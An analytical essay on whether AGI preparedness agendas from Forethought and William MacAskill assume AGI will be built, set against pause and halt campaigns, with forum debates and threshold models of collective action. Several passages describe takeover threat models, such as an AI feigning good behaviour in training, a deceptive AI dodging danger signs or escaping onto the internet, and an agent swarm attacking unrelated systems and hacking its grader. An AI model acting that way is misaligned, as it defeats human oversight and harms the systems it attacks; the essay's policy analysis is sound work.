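# Does preparing for AGI concede that it will be built? The dispute between preparedness and stopping

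## What AGI preparedness is and what its critics want instead

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost any cognitive task about as well as an expert human. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies are openly trying to build it. AGI preparedness is work to prepare society for what AGI would bring, including upheavals in war, government, law and the economy, and the danger of losing control of the AI systems. Its best-known advocates are the research organisation Forethought and the philosopher William MacAskill, who works there. Other people who take AGI just as seriously want governments to stop the development of the most capable, or "frontier", AI models. Some of them object that preparedness work assumes AGI will be built and draws effort away from stopping development.

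### The basic terms

Definitions of AGI differ in how much they require. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, counts only a model that matches experts at lower cost and learns from as little data as they need as full AGI, though he considers GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, a first very weak AGI. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, though its definitions also vary. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), covers AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", while the campaign group ControlAI defines superintelligence as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. The difference between AGI and superintelligence matters politically because a law against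 superintelligence could leave AGI legal.

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI research and capabilities rise very fast. AI systems that can do this research improve their successors, which then do it better still. The loop sustains itself only if, over many doublings of research effort, each one at least doubles AI performance or efficiency. Otherwise, progress surges and then slows. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, put the chance of a self-accelerating loop at roughly even.

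AI takeover means that AI systems with goals of their own take control from humans. Developers now correct their models by having people spot and penalise bad behaviour, which works as long as people can recognise it. A system smarter than its overseers could behave well throughout training, copy itself widely once it is in use, and only then act on its own goals. Alignment is the effort to give AI systems the goals their developers intend, but there is no widely accepted method for doing this with systems far smarter than people.

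### Forethought's grand challenges

Moorhouse and MacAskill's paper, which Forethought published in March 2025, remains the fullest statement of the preparedness programme. They estimate that efficiency gains let developers run about ten times as many AI systems of a given ability on the same hardware each year, and that the stock of hardware grows about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these make the AI research workforce grow 25-fold a year, while the human one grows about 4%. They conclude that total research effort will grow much faster once AI systems collectively match human researchers.

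Moorhouse and MacAskill calculated that, allowing for diminishing returns, research effort must grow about 600-fold over ten years to fit a century of technological progress, at the recent pace, into that decade. In their conservative scenario, with no further growth in training runs and no feedback loop, it grows ten-million-fold. The margin is so wide that errors in the growth rates hardly matter. The argument is weaker on the step from thinking to technology, since drug trials and particle accelerators do not run faster because more minds are thinking about them. They allow another factor of ten for this, which is an assumption.

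People and institutions would not speed up to match. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect many "grand challenges" to arrive within a few years of each other. They use the term for developments whose handling would greatly affect how good the future is. They list AI takeover first but say little about it because, they say, others have covered it well.

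Most of the rest are transition problems, which remain even if AI does what its developers intend. One is new weapons, such as engineered pathogens or swarms of insect-sized drones. Another is concentration of power. Even a dictator today depends on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and an automated army and civil service would end that dependence. Automating these jobs could also produce value lock-in, a state in which the values guiding the future can no longer be changed. AI systems might themselves deserve moral consideration, but giving them political rights is awkward when they can copy themselves, because with one vote per copy, the system that copied itself fastest would win elections. Other problems include claims to resources in space, AI-driven persuasion, competition that pushes people to hand one function after another to machines, and missed opportunities, such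 as wealth that could be widely shared but ends up in few hands.

Moorhouse and MacAskill spend a whole section on the obvious reply, which is that all this can wait. If superintelligence turns out misaligned, it takes over and the other problems lapse; if it turns out aligned, it can solve them for us. They accept this for some cases. Nanotechnology will probably come late, and there is little point in searching by hand for drugs that AI will soon find. For other challenges they think waiting fails:

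- Some arrive too early. A group could seize a country with AI of middling ability, and the superintelligence that came later would belong to that group.
- Some solutions need years of lead time. Treaties, elections and the training of officials do not become quick because AI is clever.
- Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of all of them, but the winner of the race would have no reason to sign.

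Work done now can also change who gets help from advanced AI, and when. The recommendations therefore include building AI tools for forecasting and checking arguments, letting civil servants use the best models, spreading data centres across democratic countries, deciding in advance when an AI should refuse an order, and starting work on laws for digital minds and outer space. A short passage among them covers slowing the intelligence explosion.

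### MacAskill's proposal for effective altruism

In October 2025 MacAskill built on the research programme by proposing that the effective altruism movement take on the whole transition to a world with AGI. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it, and it has long supplied AI safety with staff and money. Some of its members thought it had served its purpose now that AI safety was a field of its own, while others wanted to return to global health and animal welfare.

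His menu keeps the existing causes (global health, factory farming, AI safety, the prevention of pandemics, and work on the movement itself) and adds eleven:

- the character AI systems should have
- AI welfare
- economic and political rights for AIs
- AI-driven persuasion and damage to public reasoning
- AI that improves reasoning and coordination
- coups carried out with AI
- the preservation of democracy
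- gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence step by step without any coup
- the governance of space
- risks of suffering on a vast scale
- "macrostrategy", or research on the overall picture

By his rough figures, perhaps 30% or more of the movement's teaching material would cover causes other than AI safety, pandemics, animal welfare and global health. About half of its online debate would concern the transition. About 15% of its people would work mainly on the newer causes, rising to 30% or more, and at least half would be thinking of moving into them later.

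MacAskill's boldest claim is that a person who enters one of these areas now generally does more good than one more person in technical safety research or safety-related governance. His reason is that these areas are more neglected. Fellowships already bring people into AI safety, and some employers offer starting packages that he puts at around $1 million a year including equity, while there are hardly any routes into studying AI rights or AI-assisted coups. He gives no calculation for the comparison, and he attaches two large caveats. Few organisations in the new areas can take people on, so he expects most of those interested to work elsewhere for a while. He also grants that the case may look very weak to someone who thinks takeover is very likely.

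The essay's proposals do not include a campaign to stop AI, although MacAskill wrote in the comments that he favours slowing the intelligence explosion.

### MIRI's four trajectories

MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley that dates from 2000, worked for most of its history on the technical problem of alignment. From 2023 it turned towards policy and public communication, in the belief that the technical work would not be ready in time. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, wrote for its Technical Governance Team and compared four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. They rated each for four dangers:

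| Trajectory | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

In the US national project, the American government races to superintelligence and uses it to dominate other states. Barnett and Scher object that this plan would rush the building of something nobody can control and give rivals a reason to attack. MIRI's April 2026 *Summary* of their paper adds that even an American victory would not last, because power would pass to the AI systems.

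Light touch is close to the present arrangement, in which companies make the main decisions. It gives dangerous capabilities to anyone who can download a model, and defence may not keep up, since biological weapons look easier to make than to defend against. Threat of sabotage is a form of deterrence in which states keep one another's AI below a dangerous level by threatening cyberattacks or the destruction of data centres. This could slow AI down, but it works only while each side can see the other's projects and strike in time. A strike could also start a war.

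That leaves the off switch and halt. MIRI uses "off switch" to mean the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor and stop dangerous AI development. The halt would be a global moratorium enforced with these means, possibly for decades, until researchers have good reason to think they can proceed safely. MIRI would let work on narrow AI, for instance in medicine, continue. Barnett and Scher concede that the political will for a halt does not exist, so they mainly ask governments to build the off switch and keep the option of a halt open.

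The ratings are their own judgements and follow mainly from how they describe each scenario. They list "difficult to implement" as a drawback of the halt, but the four ratings do not measure how likely governments are to agree to one. The verdict also depends heavily on the premise, which Forethought does not share, that loss of control is the default result of building superintelligence soon.

### PauseAI and ControlAI

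In October 2024, the protest and lobbying movement PauseAI (2024) called for a treaty among all UN member states and for an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to approve large training runs. The proposal set the threshold at models more powerful than GPT-4. Companies have long since passed that threshold, and PauseAI (2025) instead called for a "temporary pause" on the most powerful general systems. The pause would end once people know how to build such systems safely and the systems are under democratic control. The 2024 proposal acknowledges that the alignment problem may have no solution, in which case the pause would never end. The movement wants a global agreement because it does not expect any company or country to give up its advantage alone. At a rally of about 90 people in Berlin on 1 November 2026, PauseAI Deutschland called on Germany to open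 negotiations with the EU and partners such as Britain.

ControlAI lobbies legislators. Its *The Direct Institutional Plan* asks each country to ban the deliberate development of superintelligence, prohibit precursors such as automated AI research, and license advanced development, with a treaty to follow. The ban on precursors considerably narrows the difference between banning superintelligence and banning AGI, since an AI that can do any expert's job can presumably do an AI researcher's. ControlAI counts more than 100 British lawmakers among its supporters. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that by September 2026, bills in both the United States and Britain sought to ban superintelligence.

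Campaigners use "halt" and "pause" loosely, and PauseAI has used both for the same demand. Here a halt is an enforced stop to frontier development with no fixed end date, and a pause is a stop that ends when stated conditions are met. A slowdown makes frontier AI advance more slowly without stopping it. The July 2026 plan by Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors is a slowdown. They want to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, partly to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Society would also face the transition problems after a pause ended or governments lifted a halt.

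### Five claims in one objection

The complaint against AGI preparedness combines several claims that could be true or false separately. The mildest is that preparedness assumes AGI will be built. Greg Colbourn, who wants a moratorium, made this claim in a forum discussion of Moorhouse and MacAskill's paper, a week after Forethought published it. He wrote that the paper's section on preparedness treats an intelligence explosion as inevitable, which anyone can check by reading the section. Assuming that AGI will be built would not be a serious fault by itself, because people plan for floods that they are also trying to prevent.

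It becomes serious if such talk makes AGI seem inevitable to others and so harder to stop. ControlAI blames a story of technological inevitability for years of inaction, though it is criticizing scientists and company executives, not Forethought.

A different claim is that preparedness cannot work without a pause. Michael Dickens argues for a version of this in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (2025), where "post-alignment problems" is his name for the transition problems. If he is right, preparedness advocates' own goals give them reason to put a pause first.

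Some of the people in MacAskill's 15%, and some of the money to pay them, might otherwise have gone to campaigns for a stop. How much is an empirical question, and MacAskill's own comparison was with safety work, not with such campaigns.

The last claim is that preparation weakens political support for stopping even if it takes nobody away from the campaigns. Wei Dai, a former cryptography researcher, raised this in the comments on MacAskill's essay. He fears that a movement to solve the transition problems would fill with people whose income and status depend on having good answers, and that they would be hard to persuade that the answers won't be ready in time.

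## Do preparedness agendas assume that AGI will be built?

Colbourn accused Forethought's paper of treating an intelligence explosion as inevitable, and added in the same comment that the words "pause" and "moratorium" appear nowhere in it. Searching the paper can settle the claim about the words. It is harder to settle whether the paper "assumes" an intelligence explosion, because Colbourn and Fin Moorhouse, who answered him in the same discussion, understood "assumes" differently.

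### What a search of the paper finds

Colbourn is right about the words. Neither "pause" nor "moratorium" occurs in the body of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. "Inevitable" occurs once, where Moorhouse and MacAskill write that there is "nothing fully inevitable about the ordering" of AI methods and products. They mean that people can influence which AI tools come first, and they want tools that help with reasoning to come early. They do not ask if people could also influence whether the most powerful systems are built.

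"Slow" turns up more. The forecast of a century's progress in a decade holds on a path where the world keeps scaling AI "without collectively agreeing to slow down", so Moorhouse and MacAskill do recognise that there is another path. They return to it in the section on preparedness, where "Slowing the intelligence explosion" is the last of six general measures. They offer three ways to do it:

- The leading power, for instance the United States with its allies, builds up a large lead and spends some of it on caution when progress is fastest. It might keep the lead by agreement if it credibly promised to share power and benefits with the countries behind it.
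- Governments adopt rules that make sense anyway, such as compulsory safety tests before release, and these slow development as a side effect. The rules would probably need international agreement, or they would simply favour countries without them.
- Developers start the intelligence explosion earlier, so that it is spread over more time. Any improvement in algorithms that people find now is one that AI cannot find later, and the feedback loop would run short of computing power sooner.

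None of the three ideas involves stopping, and two involve pressing ahead. Colbourn wrote "Yes!" beside the opening sentence of the passage, but he called the third idea "terrible and reckless", because nobody knows at what point AI systems would begin to improve themselves rapidly. Moorhouse agreed that the idea would be reckless if it accidentally made such a runaway process more likely or made it happen sooner. He thought the uncertainty was a reason to measure how much AI speeds up AI research and to get developers to report the results.

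The passage is also easy to miss, because neither the six recommendations in the introduction nor the closing sections mention slowing. Moorhouse and MacAskill's summary of what preparation should focus on includes getting "helpful superintelligence earlier in time". Colbourn objected that this increases the risk of takeover. Moorhouse replied that he was stressing "helpful" and did not want to speed up frontier AI in general.

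*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes several measures that could be part of a stop, but they serve other purposes there. Moorhouse and MacAskill propose a "trigger point" that would mark the start of the intelligence explosion, for example when AI has automated half the work of machine learning researchers. A pause could begin at that point, but they want it as an alarm, so that people notice a gradual change. They also suggest that computer scientists form a union and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain red lines. They add that this would have to happen soon, since researchers lose their leverage once AI does their work.

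The paper is also open to some prohibitions. It would consider banning some designs for digital minds, and it floats an agreement that nobody should send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, "at least temporarily", so that society has time to think with the help of superintelligence. This is in effect a moratorium. A stop advocate would make the same argument for a moratorium on superintelligence, except that society would have to think without superintelligent help. The paper gives no reason why the argument should apply only to space probes.

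### Planning, predicting, omitting and endorsing

"Assuming that AGI will be built" can mean at least four things. A writer can plan for AGI in case it comes, predict that it will come, leave stopping it out of the options considered, or endorse building it. These are independent of one another. For example, a writer can predict AGI without wanting it to be built.

Moorhouse and MacAskill plan for an intelligence explosion but write that "we can't be sure" one will happen this century. They argue that for much of the preparation, little is lost if it turns out to be unnecessary. They compare it to home insurance, which people have to buy before they see smoke. In his reply, Moorhouse accepted that the paper "assumes" an intelligence explosion in the sense that it is conditional on one, as its title suggests, and does not assert that there will be one. He agreed that an intelligence explosion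 was not inevitable and that there were "levers to pull" that affect its chances.

They also predict that an intelligence explosion is "more likely than not this century" and think it may well begin within a decade. That is far from calling it inevitable, but the ways they list in which the forecast could fail are all technical: scaling could end, progress in algorithms could slow, or deep learning could turn out to matter only as much as the personal computer. They do not list the possibility that governments forbid it. Their wording also becomes firmer between the abstract, where they write of what an intelligence explosion "would bring", and the conclusion, where they write of the challenges it "will bring" and "the magnitude of what's coming".

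The justified criticism of Moorhouse and MacAskill is that they leave out the option of stopping. They explain why they say little about AI takeover, and they respond at length to the idea of leaving the other problems to superintelligence. But they don't respond to the idea of not building superintelligence until society is ready, or explain why they leave it out. They close by saying that preparation could make the difference between "an intelligence explosion that empowers humanity and one that overwhelms it", without mentioning a future that has no intelligence explosion.

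The closest thing to a reason for assuming that AGI will be built is in a footnote to the June 2025 version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The paper predicts strong pressure to remove regulations that hold back the construction of power stations and chip factories. Some places might resist, but "it only takes a few countries to break ranks", because those countries would grow so much faster. This is an argument against restraint by individual countries, and it concerns power stations and factories. Stop advocates accept much of it and therefore ask for a treaty, which the footnote does not discuss.

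Moorhouse and MacAskill do not strictly endorse building superintelligence, since they nowhere recommend that companies do it, but they do look forward to some of the results. They want society to "enjoy the fruits of the intelligence explosion", list shared abundance among the opportunities, and say they are not arguing that faster progress would be worse than the usual kind. Readers who expect superintelligence to kill everyone will probably take these statements as approval. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it more likely than not that humans stay in control, so for them the benefits belong in a fair description of what might happen.

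MacAskill's October 2025 essay is harder to classify because of how he uses the word AGI. Its title, *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, implies that this age has already begun, which is partly true on his loose definition. But most of the age he wants the movement to work on is still to come, and he plans for it without proposing to prevent it.

Stop advocates make predictions too. In *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems*, Michael Dickens writes that "by strong default" superintelligence will end liberal democracy, and that on the current trajectory a small group will end up with dictatorial control over it. These statements are at least as grim and as confident as anything in Forethought's paper. Nobody would accuse him of conceding that superintelligence will be built, because he also discusses how to prevent it. A prediction by itself therefore does little to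 support Colbourn's charge. It looks like a premise when the options listed with it don't include stopping.

### Moorhouse's reply to Colbourn

Moorhouse conceded that "perhaps we should have emphasised more that pausing is an option." He supposed that he and Colbourn disagreed about how productive and feasible a pause on frontier development would be, because Colbourn was campaigning for one and he was not. So the omission reflected a judgement about pausing, at least in his case, though he gave no argument for it.

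The paper suggests that society would become more cautious if it captured more of AI's wealth before the technology became catastrophically dangerous, since richer people spend more on safety. Colbourn asked how that could happen without a pause. Moorhouse thought it could, especially if automated AI research did not set off a rapid feedback loop. He granted that a pause could make the wealth more likely to come first, but it might also prevent much of that wealth if most of it came from frontier models.

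They also disagreed about "if–then" commitments, in which a developer or government promises to act once a stated danger sign appears. Colbourn thought an AI might already have escaped onto the internet by the time anyone verified the sign, and he wanted an immediate moratorium. Moorhouse accepted that crude versions could take effect too late, because a deceptive AI might know what the sign was and avoid showing it. But most of the policies he had in mind addressed dangers other than takeover. He also doubted that a moratorium on all frontier development would be any easier to put into practice.

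Colbourn thought the paper made a more serious assumption, that humans will keep control of superintelligence. Most of the paper's challenges arise only if they do, and nobody has shown that they can. He put the chance of AI takeover at about 90%. On that view, the first grand challenge on the list outweighs the rest, and the sensible course is to prevent superintelligence from being built.

Moorhouse answered with a calculation. Suppose one person puts the chance of takeover at 60% and another at 1%, but they agree about how tractable and how neglected each kind of work is. The first should value work against takeover 60 times as highly as the second. The other challenges matter only if there is no takeover, and the first person puts the chance of that at 40%, the second at 99%. The first should therefore value work on those challenges about 0.4 times as highly. Even a very pessimistic person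 discounts this work by much less than one might expect. With Colbourn's own 90% in place of the 60%, the factor is 10 divided by 99, or about a tenth.

Colbourn did not accept that the remaining tenth was worth preparing for. He attributed most of it to exotic factors beyond human control, and he thought stopping was the only workable way to prevent a takeover. If that is right, the calculation fails, because preparation is useful almost only in futures where somebody has first stopped AI. Yet he also wrote that the other challenges would become relevant once people knew how to build superintelligence safely, or once the world had collectively decided to accept whatever risk was left. His objection is therefore partly about the order of the work, and an agenda that never mentions stopping does not help readers decide what should come first.

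### Do other agendas weigh a pause?

Dickens extends the complaint to the whole field. In *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems*, he writes that research agendas on the transition problems rarely propose pausing or slowing AI development. He accepts that the researchers may think this a bad response, but he would then expect them to consider and reject it, and he says "they don't address it at all". He adds that if he is wrong that a pause is the best answer, somebody still needs to explain why the other answers are better.

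He names no agendas, but his charge is half right about Forethought's paper. In it, Moorhouse and MacAskill propose slowing down and give three ways of doing it, with some of the difficulties of each, but they do not weigh a pause. The difference matters because an intelligence explosion would still happen if it were slowed, and several of their own arguments for more time would support a pause even more strongly.

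Four documents from the two sides of the dispute show how differently writers handle the question:

| Document | Is stopping among the options? | Is it weighed against others? | Is work towards it proposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | No, only slowing | No | No, but three ways to slow down |
| *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* | No | No, the newer causes are compared with safety work | No |
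| *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* | Yes | Yes, against three other trajectories | Yes, building the off switch |
| *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* | Yes | In part, with feasibility mostly left aside | Yes, advocacy for a pause |

The two preparedness documents have the same gap, but MacAskill worked on both, so they are weak evidence about the field. Barnett and Scher's comparison for MIRI includes bad lock-in, which is also on Forethought's list, so such problems and a halt can clearly be discussed together. Barnett and Scher's ratings and Dickens's essay both largely leave aside how likely governments are to agree to a stop. Dickens says that a full discussion of tractability is outside the scope of his essay. He expects a pause to be easier to achieve than quickly solving every transition problem, but he does not try to demonstrate this.

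Pause advocates have sometimes neglected the main case against a pause, just as preparedness advocates may have neglected the case for one. Dickens acknowledges this, writing that he cannot say with confidence that pause advocacy is the best thing to do, only that nothing else looks clearly better. In the comments, he explains that he wants people who work on transition problems to change their minds about pausing, or at least to engage with the possibility.

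The comments contain a little evidence on each side. One commenter, who had put a version of the argument to MacAskill, reported getting no response. Another, who thinks about the transition problems, said that the world should be preparing to pause or slow down for this kind of reason, preferably when AI could speed up work on these problems and with more care to avoid concentrating power. So people interested in these problems can still discuss a pause, even if those who write agendas have tended not to.

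### How Bensinger misread MacAskill

When a document leaves its author's beliefs unstated, readers may guess at them. Rob Bensinger of MIRI guessed wrong about MacAskill in 2025, and readers could learn more about MacAskill's view of stopping from the correction than from his agendas.

The occasion was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Bensinger's colleagues Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they call for a worldwide halt. MacAskill posted a short review on Twitter, where it had more than 100,000 views. He called the risk of takeover "enormously important" but thought poorly of the book's arguments, and he dismissed its proposal in one sentence. He wrote that a ban was extremely unlikely to happen and distracted from technical and policy work that people could be doing now. He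 added that it could do harm if governments implemented it badly, because stopping the leaders would let others catch up and leave more competitors if development resumed.

This is the kind of explicit rejection Dickens looks for in the agendas, although it is very short. Bensinger read it as much more than a rejection of one proposal. As far as he could tell, MacAskill accepted that companies were racing to build something that threatened the whole world, and he was "more or less calling on governments to sit back and let it happen".

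Bensinger based this reading on MacAskill's description of how alignment might proceed in steps. People would align or control an AI somewhat weaker than AGI, then use its help to align the next one, and so on up to superintelligence. To Bensinger this sounded like a proposal to go through these steps as fast as possible. In his view, the proposal would make sense only to someone who believed that alignment would be fairly easy, that progress would stay gradual, that even the least careful companies would act responsibly, and that whoever ended up with superintelligence would use it well. Nobody could reasonably be more than 90% sure of all four, he argued, which left at least a 10% chance of ruin.

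The reasoning is sound if MacAskill was recommending the climb, but not if he was only describing how events might go. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, told Bensinger that he was putting too much weight on a single paragraph. Habryka agreed that, taken literally, MacAskill's sentence about the ban implied "a kind of crazy worldview". But he thought MacAskill had meant to reject an immediate global ban enforced with crude tools, such as a rule against owning more than eight AI chips. He guessed that MacAskill would support monitoring of computing power, regulation that allows a slowdown, and perhaps a pause under certain conditions. Habryka still disliked the review, partly because he thought it misrepresented what the book proposed.

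Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, called Bensinger's account "a ridiculous straw man". He understood MacAskill to put the chance of AI takeover at perhaps 5%, to consider that far too high, and to think the companies reckless and incompetent about the danger. In his account, MacAskill did not think people were being careful, but was more hopeful than MIRI because he expected a better outcome even if they were not very careful.

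Shlegeris also said he often saw people at MIRI mistake predictions for plans. When someone says that a thing will probably be fine because of some consideration, people there hear a plan that is guaranteed to make it fine, even though the consideration is often only a supposed fact about the world. Colbourn's complaint about Forethought's paper risks a similar mistake, although he could at least point to a real omission.

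Bensinger admitted that he had been overconfident. He had not known enough of MacAskill's other writing, and still partly associated him with an earlier period when, as Bensinger saw it, MacAskill worried little about near-term catastrophes. He said he should have listed the possible readings and asked MacAskill which one he meant. He also offered to add a correction to the top of his post.

He still maintained that MacAskill had been "cagey or spin-y" and could easily have prevented the misunderstanding. He thought most readers of the review would not realise that its author found the situation frightening, considered the companies reckless or wanted governments to monitor computing power. If MacAskill did believe those things, he argued, then MacAskill agreed with MIRI on the points that mattered most for policy, and whether the risk was 20% or 50% or higher was secondary. Shlegeris disagreed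 that the review would mislead people. He pointed out that the book centred on its most extreme claim, so a reviewer was entitled to respond to it.

MacAskill eventually replied himself. He rejected the claim that he wanted governments to sit back, writing, "I really don't think that!" He also denied wanting a race, and he denied opposing the monitoring of computing power, since he thought it good for society to have more options and levers. He admitted that his sentence on governing computing power was poorly worded. He was "somewhat sympathetic" to the criticism that the review had a "missing mood", meaning that it lacked the alarm expected from someone with his beliefs. He then expressed that alarm, writing that the current situation was crazy and that it would be "extremely valuable to have the option to slow down AI development in the future".

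Supporting an option in this way falls well short of supporting a halt. MacAskill favours doing many helpful things at once, including creating mechanisms for slowing down, but he was undecided about whether slowing AI at that moment would be good or bad. Bensinger was therefore wrong about what MacAskill wanted from governments but right that a real disagreement remained.

Forethought's researchers have made all their clearest statements on stopping in replies to critics. Moorhouse told Colbourn that the paper should have emphasised pausing more, and MacAskill told Bensinger that he wanted the option to slow down. People who read only the paper and the essay would learn that a slower intelligence explosion might be safer, but not that Moorhouse regards a pause as a real option, or why MacAskill thinks a worldwide ban is a bad bet.

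## How calling AGI inevitable could make it harder to stop

Predicting that a political campaign will fail can make it more likely to fail, because many people want to know whether a campaign will succeed before they join. Predictions about floods have no such effect on whether the flood comes. MacAskill wrote that a worldwide ban on superintelligence was extremely unlikely to happen, and anyone who believed this forecast had less reason to work for a ban. If enough people reason this way, the forecast comes true partly because they believed it.

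### How a forecast can fulfil itself

Suppose a legislator wants frontier AI development to stop. If she is among the first to call for a halt, her colleagues may think her a crank, and the effort will probably fail. If forty colleagues join her, the risk to her reputation is smaller and the chance of success is larger. So she backs a halt only if she expects enough others to back it. Talk of inevitability lowers that expectation, and she keeps quiet. The next legislator then sees one fewer supporter and keeps quiet too.

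Suppose ten legislators think like this, and each would back a halt if at least five others did. If they all expect the others to back it, all ten will, and if they all expect the others not to, none will. Either expectation turns out to be correct, and it alone determines the outcome, because the legislators want the same thing in both cases.

People usually differ in how willing they are to act before others do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled the effects of these differences in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does, which is the point where the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks. His main example was a riot in a crowd of 100, but he meant the model to cover strikes, voting and other choices that depend on what other people do.

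The example also works with ten people whose thresholds run from 0 to 9. The person with threshold 0 backs a halt whatever anyone else does. The person with threshold 1 then joins, which makes two supporters and brings in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have joined. But if talk of inevitability raises the second person's threshold from 1 to 2, nobody joins the first supporter and the campaign ends, even though the average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

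| Change to the thresholds 0 to 9 | Number who join |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| The person at 1 moves to 2 | 1 |
| The person at 8 moves to 9 | 8 |
| The person at 1 moves to 2, and the person at 9 moves to 0 | 10 |

The effect therefore depends on who becomes more hesitant. The campaign loses two supporters if a late joiner is discouraged, but nine if the first follower is. One new person who is willing to act regardless of how many others do can also restart the stalled group. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the general rule that everyone joins only if, for each number L from zero up to one less than the size of the group, more than L people have thresholds of L or below. The stalled group fails this condition at L = 1, because only one person has a threshold of 1 or below.

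Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what people want from what a group does. In his example, two crowds are almost identical, but everyone riots in one and only one person riots in the other. Newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker. By the same reasoning, the lack of a large movement to halt AI is only weak evidence that few people want a halt.

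In the model, people react to the support they can see. Moorhouse and MacAskill made their most favourable remarks about pausing or slowing AI in replies to critics, so people who read only their agendas would not count either of them as a supporter. Preparedness advocates could therefore make a halt appear to have less support than it does, even if they never call AGI inevitable. They could correct this without feigning optimism, because someone who expects a halt to fail can still say how much agreement among others would win their support.

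### What the threshold model leaves out

Granovetter says that he starts from people's preferences and does not explain where they come from. This leaves a large gap in the argument about inevitability, because calling AGI inevitable is supposed to make it harder to stop by changing people's thresholds. His model shows what follows if one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, but it gives no reason to think that hearing "AGI is inevitable" would raise it.

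He also assumes that people always act once enough others have joined to meet their threshold, and never before. Macy and Evtushenko relaxed this assumption in simulations where a person has an even chance of joining when support equals their threshold, a better chance above it and a small chance below it. People who have joined can also drop out. Much of the fragility disappeared, especially in larger groups, because someone eventually joined early and others could follow. Sometimes this happened by chance even in a group where nobody was willing to go first. Macy and Evtushenko suggest this may explain surprises such as the Arab Spring and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

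A mass movement might therefore survive a lot of discouraging talk. Chance is less likely to help a treaty among a few governments, so the ten-person example probably fits it better. But governments can avoid having to stop alone by writing a treaty that takes effect only once certain countries have ratified it.

In the simple version of the model, everyone also has the same weight and can see everyone else. In reality, the United States and China matter far more to a halt than most countries, and an AI researcher may know mainly other AI researchers. No one in the model campaigns against the people who join, but AI companies have a great deal of money at stake and so have reason to. The model shows that the self-fulfilling mechanism is possible. Finding out whether it is at work in AI policy requires looking at who says AGI is inevitable and how others respond.

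### Who calls it inevitable, and why

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democratic world stopped, he wrote, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to enforce an agreement that might persuade them to stop. He thought the creation of AI was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor".

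The point about the transistor shows at most that somebody will be able to build powerful AI. Whether governments can prevent it depends on enforcement, and Amodei's own proposal counts somewhat against him. He wanted democracies to deny authoritarian states chips and the equipment to make them, and to use some of the resulting lead to proceed more cautiously. That works only if a few suppliers control something every developer needs.

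Aguirre (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same bottleneck in *Keep the Future Human*. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues that governments could cap the computing power used to train and run AI, because only a handful of companies make the specialised hardware. He calls superintelligence "far from inevitable" and says the main thing missing is political and social will. He points to limits that societies have already placed on nuclear technology, space weapons and the bioengineering of humans. These cases show that restraint is possible, but none of them promised private companies anything like the profits of AI, so they don't establish that restraint is likely here.

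Aguirre also writes of inevitability, saying that if the race continues much longer, it has "an inevitable winner: AI itself". His claim is conditional, and he makes it to persuade people to end the race. Amodei's January claim had no such condition, and a reader who accepted it would have had little reason to campaign for a stop.

Eight months later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei worried that within 6–12 months a similar swarm could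 take over the entire internet.

Amodei's plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the access of an employee, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its competitors did, so its threshold for that step is 0. The other two steps require others to act. Amodei stressed that pacing does not mean halting the training of models, and he still thinks that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or hands it to authoritarian powers.

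Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the heads of two rival companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, responded favourably. Karpf agrees that a race makes the dangers worse and insists that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, since regulation shapes what companies find profitable. But he does not want the industry to police itself, and he notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

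Amodei's change of position is some of the best evidence against taking such forecasts at face value. In January he had allowed for only a "slight moderation" in AI development. When the head of a leading company predicts that companies will not slow down, he is partly predicting his own behaviour, which he can change. His change of position is much weaker evidence about a halt, which he rejected in both essays.

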